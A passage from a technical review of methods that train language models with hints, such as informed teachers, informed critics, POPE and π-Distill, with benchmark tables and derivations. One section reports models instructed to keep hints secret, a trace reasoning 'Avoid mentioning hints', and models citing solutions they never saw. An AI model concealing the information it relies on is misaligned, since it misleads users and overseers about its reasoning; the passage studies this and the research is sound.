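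These averages count each benchmark equally, so the two small AIME sets have a large influence. More than half of the 32B model's single-answer gain comes from AIME 2024, and most of the gains with 16 attempts come from the two AIME sets together. If every problem counts equally, the single-answer gains are a steadier 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9 points. Guide also generated extra rollouts for the failed problems, so some of the benefit may come from additional sampling.

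Using hints on every problem reduced the 7B model's average from 51.0% to 41.0%, not far above the 38.4% it had before training. If the correction were exact, unnecessary hints would be wasteful but wouldn't bias the update, so the drop suggests that per-token ratios leave much of the mismatch uncorrected. Pooling the rollouts may also have contributed. Nath and colleagues give a proof that hints after failure work better than constant hints, but the inequality in its last step is reversed, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

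Their analysis also predicts where the correction helps most. For a given average advantage of the hinted rollouts, the extra improvement is proportional to p(1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate and k is the number of plain rollouts. With eight plain rollouts, the improvement is largest at a success rate of one in nine and about 44 times smaller at one in a thousand, so the theory predicts little benefit on the hardest problems, where hints are needed most.

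### Off-Context GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues present Off-Context GRPO as the only method to combine hinted sampling with this correction, but Guide used the same ratio about a year earlier. Unlike Guide, Off-Context GRPO retains clipping and uses the same prompt for all 16 rollouts in a group.

For the main experiment, they took 5,586 of the harder problems in MATH and kept the 595 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in all 64 attempts. They cut each reference solution at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length to make openings that could be added to the prompt as hints. For each problem, they chose the shortest opening that let the base model succeed at least once in eight attempts, and kept it fixed for the whole run. The training set contained both the plain and the hinted version of each problem, and the instructions for partial openings told the model not to copy or paraphrase them.

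An adaptive version chose a new opening at each step, after the plain rollouts had failed. Agrawal and colleagues also implemented several rival methods in the same setup. POPE uses the hinted update with fixed openings, and BREAD uses it with adaptive ones. PrefixRL puts the opening in the response but leaves the opening's tokens out of the update. The table gives average single-answer accuracy without hints on three sets of mathematics problems.

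| | 7B | 3B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.8% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| BREAD | 29.5% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive | 30.8% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

The comparison between POPE and the fixed version is the most useful, because both use the same openings and differ mainly in the update. The correction adds 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5 points at the three model sizes. At 7B, where the figures are averages of three runs, the largest difference is 2.7 points on Gaokao, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, but each method's Gaokao score varied by about two points between runs. The smaller models had only one run each, so the similar result at all three sizes is more persuasive than any single difference.

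At 3B and 1.5B, BREAD and PrefixRL fell below plain GRPO, while POPE stayed slightly ahead of it. Agrawal and colleagues nonetheless describe the rival methods as falling below GRPO, and conclude that small models can't handle the mismatch in the hinted update.

The correction also helped less with written hints. Across five benchmarks, plain GRPO averaged 28.3%. Off-Context GRPO averaged 29.7% with adaptively chosen hints, but 28.0% with fixed hints.

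When they left out the ratio and trained on hinted rollouts as if the plain prompt had produced them, the gradients grew sharply and the reward collapsed. This agrees with what Nath and colleagues found when they used the wrong denominator.

Agrawal and colleagues advise using the shortest hint that produces a success. They prove that if each token of an n-token hint changes a response token's log-probability by at most η, the whole hint changes that token's ratio by at most a factor of e^(nη) in either direction. They expect η to be small in ordinary text. But a hint that contains "144" could raise the log-probability of "144" in the response by 5.7, so η may be large for the tokens that matter most, and even a short hint of this kind can produce extreme ratios.

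### Fine-tuning on hinted successes

The uncorrected update works better as ordinary fine-tuning. The idea goes back to STaR, a 2022 method in which the model first tries each question without a hint. For each question the model gets wrong, STaR adds the correct answer to the prompt and has the model generate new reasoning, a step called rationalization. If the reasoning reaches the correct answer, STaR adds it to the training set as a response to the original question, without the answer in the prompt. It then fine-tunes the model and repeats the process.

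Fine-tuning of this kind is more stable, probably because it uses only successes. Reinforcement learning also makes the tokens of failed rollouts less likely. Without a hint in the prompt, some of those tokens may already be very improbable, and their log-probability can fall without limit. Even so, training on good text can do harm when the context is missing, as it did when HeRL's update left out the draft and comments that each revision was based on.

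In *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to software agents, which fix bugs and add features in real code over nearly 100 steps. Each training task comes with a correct patch but no record of how anyone arrived at it. The agent first attempts each task without a hint. DeepSeek-V3 then compares a shortened log of a failed attempt with the patch and writes a hint of two or three sentences, which goes at the end of the task description. The agent tries again from the beginning. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the agent on the successful attempts, both with and without hints, and repeat the cycle for three rounds.

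The paper doesn't state that the fine-tuning prompt omits the hint, but its aim suggests this, since the model is meant to learn from the hinted attempts and then work without hints. If the hint stayed in the prompt, the method would be a fine-tuning version of the hinted update.

The next table gives the share of tasks solved at the first attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software issues.

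| | Qwen2.5-72B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Before these rounds | 43.0% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuning on unaided successes | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Expert takes over mid-task | 45.6% | 38.6% |
| Expert chooses among the agent's proposed actions | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Same kind of hint, given mid-task | 47.2% | 41.0% |
| Hindsight Hint Distillation | 51.2% | 42.0% |

The gain on Qwen is large. The lead is smaller on GLM, where another method that asks the agent to reflect on a failed attempt and try a new approach reached 40.0%. With five attempts per task, Qwen solved 70.2% after Hindsight Hint Distillation, and the version with an expert takeover did equally well. Hindsight Hint Distillation therefore mainly helped by making first attempts more reliable. All the training tasks were in Python, but on a test in nine other programming languages, Qwen solved 21.0% of tasks at the first attempt, compared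 with 18.3% after unaided fine-tuning.

The hint writer scored lower on SWE-bench Verified than the agents it was helping, so copying a stronger model is an unlikely explanation.

### The case against an expert takeover

Wang and colleagues argue that having an expert who has seen the patch step in when the agent goes wrong produces poor training data. Suppose the agent spends 20 steps on the wrong file, and then the expert opens the right one. Nothing in those 20 steps leads to that move, so a model trained on the transcript has to memorize it. If the agent gets a hint at the start instead, it writes every step itself, including the reasoning that connects them.

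The results partly support them. The expert methods had slightly higher success rates on previously failed tasks, so a shortage of successes doesn't explain their lower final scores. The version that gave the agent a hint in the middle of the task is a closer comparison, because the agent still wrote every step. It scored four points lower on Qwen and one point lower on GLM. But the agent may have wasted its first steps before the hint arrived, and the experiment can't separate this from the problem of an unexplained change of direction.

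Wang and colleagues say that their data match the agent's policy perfectly, but this is true only while the hint is in the prompt. Without the hint, the agent's first good decision may have no visible cause, which is the same fault they find in a takeover. The fault is probably milder when the agent has written out its reasons.

### When the opening is part of the response

Methods that put the opening of a solution in the response have a further problem. The policy didn't write those tokens, so they have no old probability to use in the ratio. Assuming a ratio of 1 makes the update greatly change the probability of text that may be very unlike the policy's own.

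Leaving the opening's tokens out of the update (masking) avoids this. But the opening stays in the policy's context, so masking amounts to the hinted update and doesn't train the policy to write the opening.

In ADHint, Zhang and colleagues train on some of the opening. They set the old probability of each opening token to 1, so the ratio equals the token's current probability, which would again be 0.003 for "144". If the rollout has a negative advantage, they mask the opening so that an error in the continuation doesn't make a correct opening less likely.

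If the advantage is positive, the method adds a second weight based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about the next token. Let r be the policy's entropy at an opening token divided by its average entropy over the continuation. The weight is 1 when r is 1, about 0.71 when r is 0.75 or 1.5, and falls to 0 when r reaches 0.5 or 2. This is meant to make the policy learn mainly from parts of the opening where it is about as uncertain as in its own writing.

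Both measures helped in tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The full method averaged 59.2% over eight responses per problem, compared with 57.6% without the masking and 55.9% without the entropy weights. Plain GRPO scored 57.2%, so the openings lowered the score when the entropy weights were left out. Zhang and colleagues also found that the length of the model's unaided responses quickly approached that of the hinted ones, a sign that the model was imitating the openings' style.

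### What each choice risks

The hinted update can teach the model to depend on the hint. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that can choose between a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, and a robust method that works equally often either way, say 60% of the time. The hinted update favors the shortcut because it succeeds more often on hinted prompts, even though a policy that always takes it would score 0% on plain ones. The example assumes that the policy makes the same choice with and without the hint. A real model might instead learn to take the shortcut only when it sees a hint, in which case its performance on plain prompts would neither suffer nor improve.

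With the corrected update, the model may learn little from the problems that called for a hint, or a few large ratios may dominate the update. Agrawal and colleagues' 3B model learned very little from those problems. After training with fixed Off-Context GRPO, it solved 1.3% of its hard training problems from the plain prompt, compared with 1.0% after plain GRPO and 6.1% after POPE, which uses the hinted update. The corrected update did better on new problems, however. At 7B, the gap on the hard training problems nearly disappeared, with 6.2% for Off-Context GRPO and 6.8% for POPE.

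The uncorrected update can teach a model to imitate reasoning that the plain prompt doesn't support. One of Wang and colleagues' training tasks asks for a new argument called `suffixes` in a function of pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The hint, drawn from the real patch, uses the name `result_names` instead. If a successful attempt made with the hint goes into the training set without it, the model learns to replace the name the user asked for with one that appears nowhere in the request.

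## Giving the hint to a teacher or a critic instead

The policy can attempt the prompt without the hint while a second model uses the hint to turn the attempt into a training signal. The policy then trains on the same prompt it attempted, so the update needs no importance ratio to correct for removing the hint.

The second model can be a teacher, which gives its own probabilities for each token of the policy's response, or a critic, which predicts whether a partial response will end in success.

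### The informed teacher

The teacher is usually a copy of the policy with the hint added to its prompt. The policy first writes a rollout y from the plain prompt x. At each point in the rollout, the teacher reads x, the hint h and the text so far, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then moves the policy's probabilities toward the teacher's. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities, and here both are versions of the same model. *VASPO* (2026) gives the standard loss, which averages over the T tokens of a rollout:

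$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,h,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are. The bar marks the teacher, which the update treats as fixed.

Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.6, and they agree on how to divide the rest among the other tokens. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common choice for D, the loss at this point is

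$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.75$$

The update raises the token's score in proportion to the gap between the probabilities, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and lowers the scores of the other tokens. The increase shrinks to zero as the policy's probability for the token approaches 0.6. Since the loss doesn't use the reward, it provides a gradient even when all eight rollouts have failed.

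Many methods put the policy first in the divergence. This order is called reverse KL, and it weights each token by how likely the policy is to write it. It reduces the push in this example to 0.23. The difference is much larger for "144" in the problem of counting the pairs with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, where the probability was 0.003 without the hint and 0.9 with it. The standard order gives a push of 0.897, and reverse KL gives 0.024. Reverse KL therefore gives a smaller push when the teacher prefers something the policy would hardly ever write, but, much like the corrected update, it does little to teach the policy a missing step.

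### Hints from what happened next

In *OpenClaw-RL*, a judge model scores each response +1, 0 or −1 based on the user reply or tool result that follows it. If that reply or result contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a hint, which is given to an informed teacher. For example, "you should have checked the file first" leads to a score and a hint, while "Thanks, looks good" leads only to a score. The loss adds a reinforcement learning term for the score to a distillation term for the hint.

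A vague hint can make the teacher's predictions very different from the policy's, so the program compares several candidate hints. For each one, it checks the policy's four most probable next tokens against the teacher's, and it picks the hint with the most overlap over the whole response. It also caps the difference between the teacher's and the policy's log-probabilities for each token. With a cap of 1, the token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 counts as a difference of 1 instead of 1.79.

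The main test used simulated users with preferences they didn't state at first. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The test counted the sessions until the model's first reply suited the user three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, combining the scores with distillation took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for the scores alone and 29.7 for distillation alone. Two memory tools that leave the weights unchanged took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, about the same as the memory tools at 15.1.

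With a 32-billion-parameter model, the combined method beat scores alone when hints were chosen by overlap, but not when they were chosen at random. It took 12.5 sessions with hints chosen by overlap and 16.1 with random hints, while scores alone took 15.8. The preferences were easy to satisfy, since a grading reply only had to reach 100 tokens, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on problems the model can't solve. The method also beat outcome rewards alone in a mathematics run, where the judge had the correct answer and instructions not to reveal details of the solution.

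### Critiques of failed searches

*HindSearch* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent gets a reward only if its answer exactly matches the correct one. After each failure, a judge model reads the attempt and the correct answer, then writes one or two sentences on what the agent should have done differently. The teacher, a copy of the agent from before training, reads this critique.

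The teacher's probabilities are used only to train the search queries in failed attempts. Ordinary GRPO handles the rest, including the final answer, so the distillation loss never directly trains the agent to write an answer that the critique may have revealed. For each query token, the weight of the update is the teacher's log-probability minus the policy's, limited to between 0 and 1. A token with probability 0.1 under the policy and 0.6 under the teacher gets a weight of 1, and a token gets 0 if it is less likely under the teacher than under the policy.

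This loss can therefore only reinforce words that the agent already used. If the critique recommends searching for a film's director and the agent never typed "director", the loss cannot reinforce that word, only the parts of the old search that fit the recommendation.

Even so, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 39.4% on seven question sets, compared with 33.6% for the best earlier method, which used GRPO without critiques. The gain was about 5.8 points both on the two sets used in training and on the other five, so the agent is unlikely to have simply memorized answers.

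When the judge didn't have the correct answer, its critiques led to an average of only 34.7%. A smaller judge that had the answer led to just 34.8%, so the critiques needed both the answer and a capable judge. The method was also sensitive to the choice of loss and teacher. Using OpenClaw-RL's loss reduced the average to 32.7%, though Liu and colleagues caution that it was designed for other tasks. When they replaced the teacher with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, training collapsed within tens of steps.

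### Training hinted and plain behavior together

Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, but users can still record the actions those models take as agents. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model could learn from the actions alone. They recorded successful runs of DeepSeek V3.1 and made three kinds of hint from them: the complete tool calls, only the tool names, and a short summary written by the model in training.

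They tested an informed teacher with reverse KL, keeping the ordinary reward as well. Their main method, π-Distill, has the hinted model write the rollouts. It uses these rollouts to train both behaviors in a single set of weights:

$$J = \alpha\, J_{\text{hinted}} + (1-\alpha)\, J_{\text{plain}}$$

The first term is essentially the hinted update, with a penalty for straying from what the model would do without the hint:

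$$J_{\text{hinted}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,h)}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The penalty encourages successes that the plain model could plausibly imitate. The second term applies the corrected update to the same rollouts, with the same kind of penalty. Setting α to 1 trains only the hinted behavior, and setting it to 0 trains only the plain behavior.

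Penaloza and colleagues train how the model behaves when given a hint, because small models often can't use hints well. In some settings, hints lowered the success rate at first and helped only after training.

The next table gives success rates without hints on two benchmarks. Travel Planner tests trip planning under constraints, and τ-Bench retail simulates customer service in a shop. The third row shows a common industry recipe, which needs the stronger model's full reasoning.

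| | Travel Planner, 4B | Retail, 4B | Travel Planner, 8B | Retail, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3) | 17.6% | 5.0% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 15.2% | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitating full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 26.4% | 23.3% | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Informed teacher | 29.8% | 23.1% | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, plain behavior only (α = 0) | 28.5% | 25.3% | 40.7% | 31.1% |
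| π-Distill, both (α = 0.5) | 33.8% | 22.6% | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, hinted behavior only (α = 1) | 28.2% | 22.5% | 44.1% | 29.7% |

With the 8B model, every version of π-Distill beat the industry recipe, even though π-Distill used only the recorded actions. The best version came within a point of DeepSeek V3.1's 45.0% on Travel Planner, but DeepSeek was well ahead on retail, with 51.3%.

The ranking of the three versions is less certain. The figures are averages of three runs, and the joint version's Travel Planner score varied by about seven points between runs. The scores also come from the best stretch of each run, and the hinted methods had a choice of three kinds of hint. These choices probably inflate the results somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the 17-point lead over plain reinforcement learning.

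The best choice of what to train depended on how much the hint changed the model's behavior. Training only the plain behavior worked well with tool names on the retail tasks, because those hints were useful but changed the behavior little. Training only the hinted behavior failed with the same hints, because the model learned to ignore them. Training both was the worst choice in only one of 16 settings. The informed teacher usually did best with the most detailed hints, unless those hints moved the teacher too far from the policy.

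### Secret hints that don't stay secret

Penaloza and colleagues didn't want the model to refer to its hints, since the finished model wouldn't have any. They labelled the hints as secret information and told the model never to mention them. In one prompt, they also threatened a penalty if it did.

These instructions didn't work. The share of hinted rollouts containing at least one word such as "secret", "privileged" or "hint" rose during training with all three kinds of hint. Deducting 0.1 from the reward for each mention reduced the share only slightly and made no noticeable difference to task performance. On plain prompts, however, the share for Qwen3-8B did not rise meaningfully over 300 training steps.

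A word search is a crude test for leaks because it misses a model that uses the secret information without naming it and flags one that only repeats the instruction not to mention it. In one trace from an early experiment, the model's reasoning ends with "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically". The search would count this as a leak, although the model was trying to conceal the hint.

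In another experiment, the leak did reach plain prompts. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes models that, after training with an informed teacher, wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had only the question. The training method may explain the difference. With an informed teacher, the model learns the teacher's wording directly on plain prompts, whereas π-Distill's hinted update reinforces such phrases only when a hint is present.

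### The case against informed teachers

Several papers from 2026 question whether a model with the answer makes a good teacher. Harne and colleagues found that informed teachers can bias solutions. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found that such teachers can suppress self-correction, and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) found that the gains from them can be unstable. Li and colleagues list these findings in their paper on using hints to decide how strongly to train on each turn.

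Losing self-correction is a particular problem for "thinking" models, which write long exploratory reasoning and often stop to check it. A teacher with the solution in its prompt can predict the next correct step without checking, so it may assign low probability to words such as "wait". The policy then learns to skip checks it still needs.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with worked solutions as the teacher's hints. When the model used its thinking mode during training, its accuracy fell by 9.8 points on AIME 2024, 10.8 on AIME 2025 and 8.3 on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. When thinking was off during training, accuracy stayed about the same. Every test allowed thinking, whichever mode was used in training. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes similar experiments in which privileged information reduced the accuracy of thinking models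 by up to 17% in relative terms but helped instruction-tuned models.

In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that trained models cited a reference they couldn't see and that teachers discouraged rechecking at uncertain steps. To correct this, they identified two directions in the model's internal activations, one associated with citing the reference and the other with reconsidering. When computing the teacher's probabilities, they shifted its activations away from the first direction and toward the second. Both behaviors returned to the base model's rates, and accuracy on AIME and HMMT was higher than with ordinary self-distillation. Outperforming ordinary self-distillation is a weak test if that method makes thinking models worse, but the experiment suggests that changing the teacher can repair some of the harm.

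Another objection is that a hint can help the teacher solve a problem without making it a better teacher. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 hint set-ups on three agent benchmarks with three models. How much a hint improved the teacher's own performance did not reliably predict how much the policy would learn. Strong disagreement between teacher and policy at the steps where the policy had gone wrong was a better predictor. The paper also found that fixed hints can become redundant as training continues and can encourage overfitting on small datasets.

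*PAST* (2026) proves that a teacher that would always succeed at a task can still teach the policy nothing. Suppose a response is a string of ten bits, and the verifier accepts it only if all ten are equal. A policy that chooses each bit at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher's hint is the policy's finished response, and the teacher always predicts that response's last bit. If the teacher wrote its own response, it would repeat that bit ten times and succeed. But at any point in the policy's response, the last bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Over many rollouts, the teacher therefore predicts 0 and 1 equally often, just as the policy does, so the average update is zero.

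The proof assumes that the policy couldn't have predicted the hint from what it had seen. Hints drawn from later events can meet this condition, but a reference solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself. In principle, the policy can therefore learn to match the teacher, though it may do so by imitating the teacher's confidence without doing the work needed to justify it.

Researchers also disagree about how much the teacher should see. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) argues that a full solution ties the teacher to one wording and one order of steps, and proposes an outline of the problem's structure instead. But in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses a different loss, Qwen3-4B scored 77.3% on AIME 2024 when the teacher had the full solution and 76.8% when it had only the answer. The difference was less than half a point on two other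 competitions.

### The informed critic

A critic has a more limited role than a teacher. It reads a partial response and predicts the final reward, without recommending any tokens. An informed critic also reads the hint. The advantage of the next token is then the actual reward minus the prediction:

$$A_t = R - V(x, h, y_{<t})$$

Unlike GRPO's group average, the critic's prediction can change as the response develops. Suppose the critic predicts a 60% chance of success, and then the policy makes an algebra mistake that causes the response to fail. The mistaken token gets an advantage of −0.6. If the critic has the reference solution, it may detect the mistake and lower its prediction to 5%, so the following tokens get only −0.05. If it didn't detect the mistake, those tokens would also get about −0.6.

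Better predictions reduce the variance, or random noise, of the update. Suppose half of all partial responses contain a mistake and succeed 10% of the time, while the other half succeed 90% of the time. A critic that can't tell them apart predicts 50% for both, and its average squared error is 0.25. If it could tell them apart, it would predict 10% and 90%, and the error would fall to 0.09, so the advantages would vary much less around zero.

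The critic's prediction doesn't change the average direction of the update. At any point in a response, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so

$$\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\nabla\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t}) = \nabla\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t}) = 0$$

Subtracting the same number from the reward whichever token comes next doesn't change the policy's average update, so even a bad critic only adds noise. This holds only if the critic's extra information doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to write (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *LE CRITIQUE*). A reference answer meets this condition because it is fixed in advance, but a critique of the finished response doesn't, so the critic can't use the hints that HindSearch uses. A teacher can use either kind of hint, but it changes the training objective, because the policy must then match the teacher as well as earn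 rewards.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared an informed critic with an ordinary critic and with GRPO's group average, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The informed critic produced the highest training reward in every experiment. The benefit was largest for Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell at a time and the critic had the completed grid. Without the grid, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move is right, and the ordinary critic did worse than the group average. The informed critic also helped in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, where it was given the policy's other responses to the same problem, with their rewards, instead of the correct answer. The critics needed extra computing power, which the comparison with the group average didn't fully account for.

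A higher training reward doesn't always mean better results on new problems. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trains a critic on one response per prompt instead of a group. The paper first trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on just 1,460 problems that the model could already solve. Giving the critic the correct answers made the training reward rise faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined. Cleaner updates help the policy fit its training problems, and with so few problems it soon overfit.

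With about 40,300 problems, giving the critic the correct answers improved both the training reward and AIME accuracy. In a third experiment, a judge model scored open-ended responses against a rubric. Giving the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for it to matter. They point out that the answer to a problem follows from the problem, so an ideal critic wouldn't need to see the answer. A real critic benefits because it no longer has to work the answer out.

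### Successes the policy never reaches

When only the teacher or critic sees the hint, the policy can't come to rely on reading it. But the policy also gets no help finding solutions that it wouldn't reach alone.

This limits critics most, because if a problem is so hard that every rollout fails, an accurate critic predicts failure from the start and the advantages are all close to zero. Venkatraman and colleagues ran into the underlying problem when they tested ordinary critics on Lean proofs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 got no training signal at all, so they switched to the stronger Qwen3.5-4B.

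A teacher can still recommend better tokens in a failed rollout, but only at the points the policy reaches. In the pairs problem, the teacher can recommend adding 144 only if the policy has collected the terms on one side. If the policy is trying values of x one by one, the teacher can only recommend how to continue from there. Repeated updates may make the right opening more common and let the policy reach the later steps. A teacher can therefore help with some problems that a critic can't, but the policy trains on a complete solution only once it has generated one itself.

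π-Distill avoids this limit by letting the model write its rollouts with the hint, but that brings back the mismatch between hinted and plain prompts. Even then, the hint has to be enough. One of the models that Penaloza and colleagues tested, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, never succeeded on either benchmark even with hints, so they first had to fine-tune it on DeepSeek's full reasoning.

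## How skills practised with hints carry over to plain prompts

Most hint methods rely on shared weights to carry the benefit of hinted practice over to plain prompts. Because the weights are shared, an update on a hinted prompt also changes how the model responds to the plain prompt. Hints are useful only if that change tends to be an improvement, which shared weights don't guarantee.

### The argument for transfer

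The usual explanation splits a solution into a first part that the model rarely finds and a second part that it could learn with practice. In the problem of counting the pairs with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, the first part is getting to (x − 12)(y − 12) = 144, and the second is counting the divisors correctly. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The hint takes the model to the factored equation, or close to it.
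2. Reinforcement learning rewards the rollouts that finish correctly, so the model gets better at finishing from there.
3. On the plain prompt, the model occasionally reaches the factored equation by itself.
4. It now usually finishes and earns the reward. The update reinforces the whole rollout, including the factoring that the hint used to supply.

Let a be the probability that the model reaches the equation from the plain prompt, and b the probability that it finishes from there. Its success rate by this route is p = ab, and the gradient is

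$$\nabla p = b\,\nabla a + a\,\nabla b$$

The first term pushes the model toward finding the equation, and it is proportional to b, so a model that almost never finishes gets almost no credit for a good start. If a is 2% and b is 1%, the model succeeds once in 5,000 attempts, and 0.16% of groups of eight rollouts are mixed. If practice with hints raises b to 60% and leaves a unchanged, the success rate rises to 1.2% and 9.2% of groups are mixed. Ordinary training can then start to raise a.

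The first step assumes that the model can use the hint. Some can't, such as R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which never succeeded in Penaloza and colleagues' experiments even with hints. The second step assumes that the hint leaves the model something worth learning, which isn't true of a hint that only gives the answer.

The third step is the most demanding. Suppose the question is how many groups of order 64 are non-abelian, and the hint gives the total number of groups, 267. The model can learn to count the 11 abelian ones and subtract to get 256. But a model that doesn't remember the number 267 has no realistic way to derive it, so *a* stays near zero however well the model does the rest. The third step also assumes that the model can apply what it learned when the preceding text is different. The equation is in the prompt when the hint is given, but otherwise it comes after the model's own algebra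 and perhaps several false starts.

The last step needs plain prompts in the training mix, and enough attempts at them to catch a success.

### POPE

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument on 256 hard mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model had failed each problem 128 times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, so few of the failures should be due to the token limit.

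For each problem, POPE tries openings of several lengths from a known solution and keeps the shortest one that leads to a success. If none does, it uses a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. The hinted prompt contains the problem, the opening, and an instruction to study the partial solution, identify the steps it covers and continue where it stops. Half of the training prompts for hard problems are hinted and the rest are plain. POPE uses the hinted update, so the model never trains on the text of the opening.

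The next table gives accuracy without hints. The hard problems are the ones used in training, while the AIME and HMMT problems are new to the model. "Any of 16" is the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training prompts | Hard, one attempt | Hard, any of 16 | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
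| Hard, plain only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Hard, plain only, plus 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Hard, with POPE, plus 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% | 67.2% |
| Hard, plain only, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| Hard, with POPE, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

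When training used only hard problems, POPE beat plain training by about two points on single attempts and by almost ten points on the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Its main effect was therefore to let the model solve more problems at least occasionally, as expected from the argument. The benchmark gains are less certain because AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3.5 points is about one problem.

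Plain training also did surprisingly well on problems chosen because the model never solved them, probably because most were very hard for the model but not out of reach. The third step has the best chance of working on such problems. If every problem had a success rate of 0.57%, the base model's unrounded average, 16 attempts would solve 8.7% of them. The base model actually solved 7.4%, so its successes were spread over many problems.

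Qu and colleagues acknowledge that hints may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and suggest that the model may then have to train on the solution directly. But when they fine-tuned the model on the complete solutions, it solved only 2.0% of the hard problems per attempt, and its AIME score fell to 33.9%, well below the base model's.

POPE also requires known solutions, which are expensive to obtain in some fields, according to *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

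### Does the model revisit what the hint told it?

Qu and colleagues explain the third step by noting that reasoning models often go back to the beginning, restate what they know and check earlier steps. When a model does this in a hinted rollout, it passes through stages of reasoning that it could also reach from the plain prompt. Because of this overlap, what the model learns in one kind of rollout is useful in the other.

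To test this, they told the model to use the opening silently, without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to it, which should reduce the overlap. The model then solved more hard problems with hints but fewer without them, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. It's a good experiment because only the instruction changed, and performance on hinted and plain prompts moved in opposite directions.

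An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, offers a slightly different explanation, called gluing. A model with a hint tends to restate the problem and then the hint before continuing. If such a rollout succeeds, the update reinforces the whole sequence. On the plain prompt, the model again begins by restating the problem, and this habit may lead it to supply the hint's content itself. In the pairs problem, a model that has often written "144" after restating the equation might become more likely to write it without a hint. The silent instruction would prevent this too, so the experiment supports both explanations and can't distinguish between them.

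Qu and colleagues also compared how the two trained models responded, without a hint, to an inequality about a cycle of positive numbers. The hint for this problem contained the start of an example in which each number is a small multiple of the one before. The model trained with the normal instruction mentioned making the later numbers very small, which is close to that idea, while the other model tried making all the numbers equal. Neither used the hint's sequence, and one problem is very little evidence.

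Agrawal and colleagues told their model not to copy or paraphrase partial openings. If they used the same instruction in their version of POPE, their results may understate how well POPE transfers to plain prompts.

### Training on hinted prompts alone

According to the fourth step, the model learns the missing first part from its successes on plain prompts. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed plain prompts from training and used only prompts with openings from correct solutions. They tested the model with openings of every length, including none.

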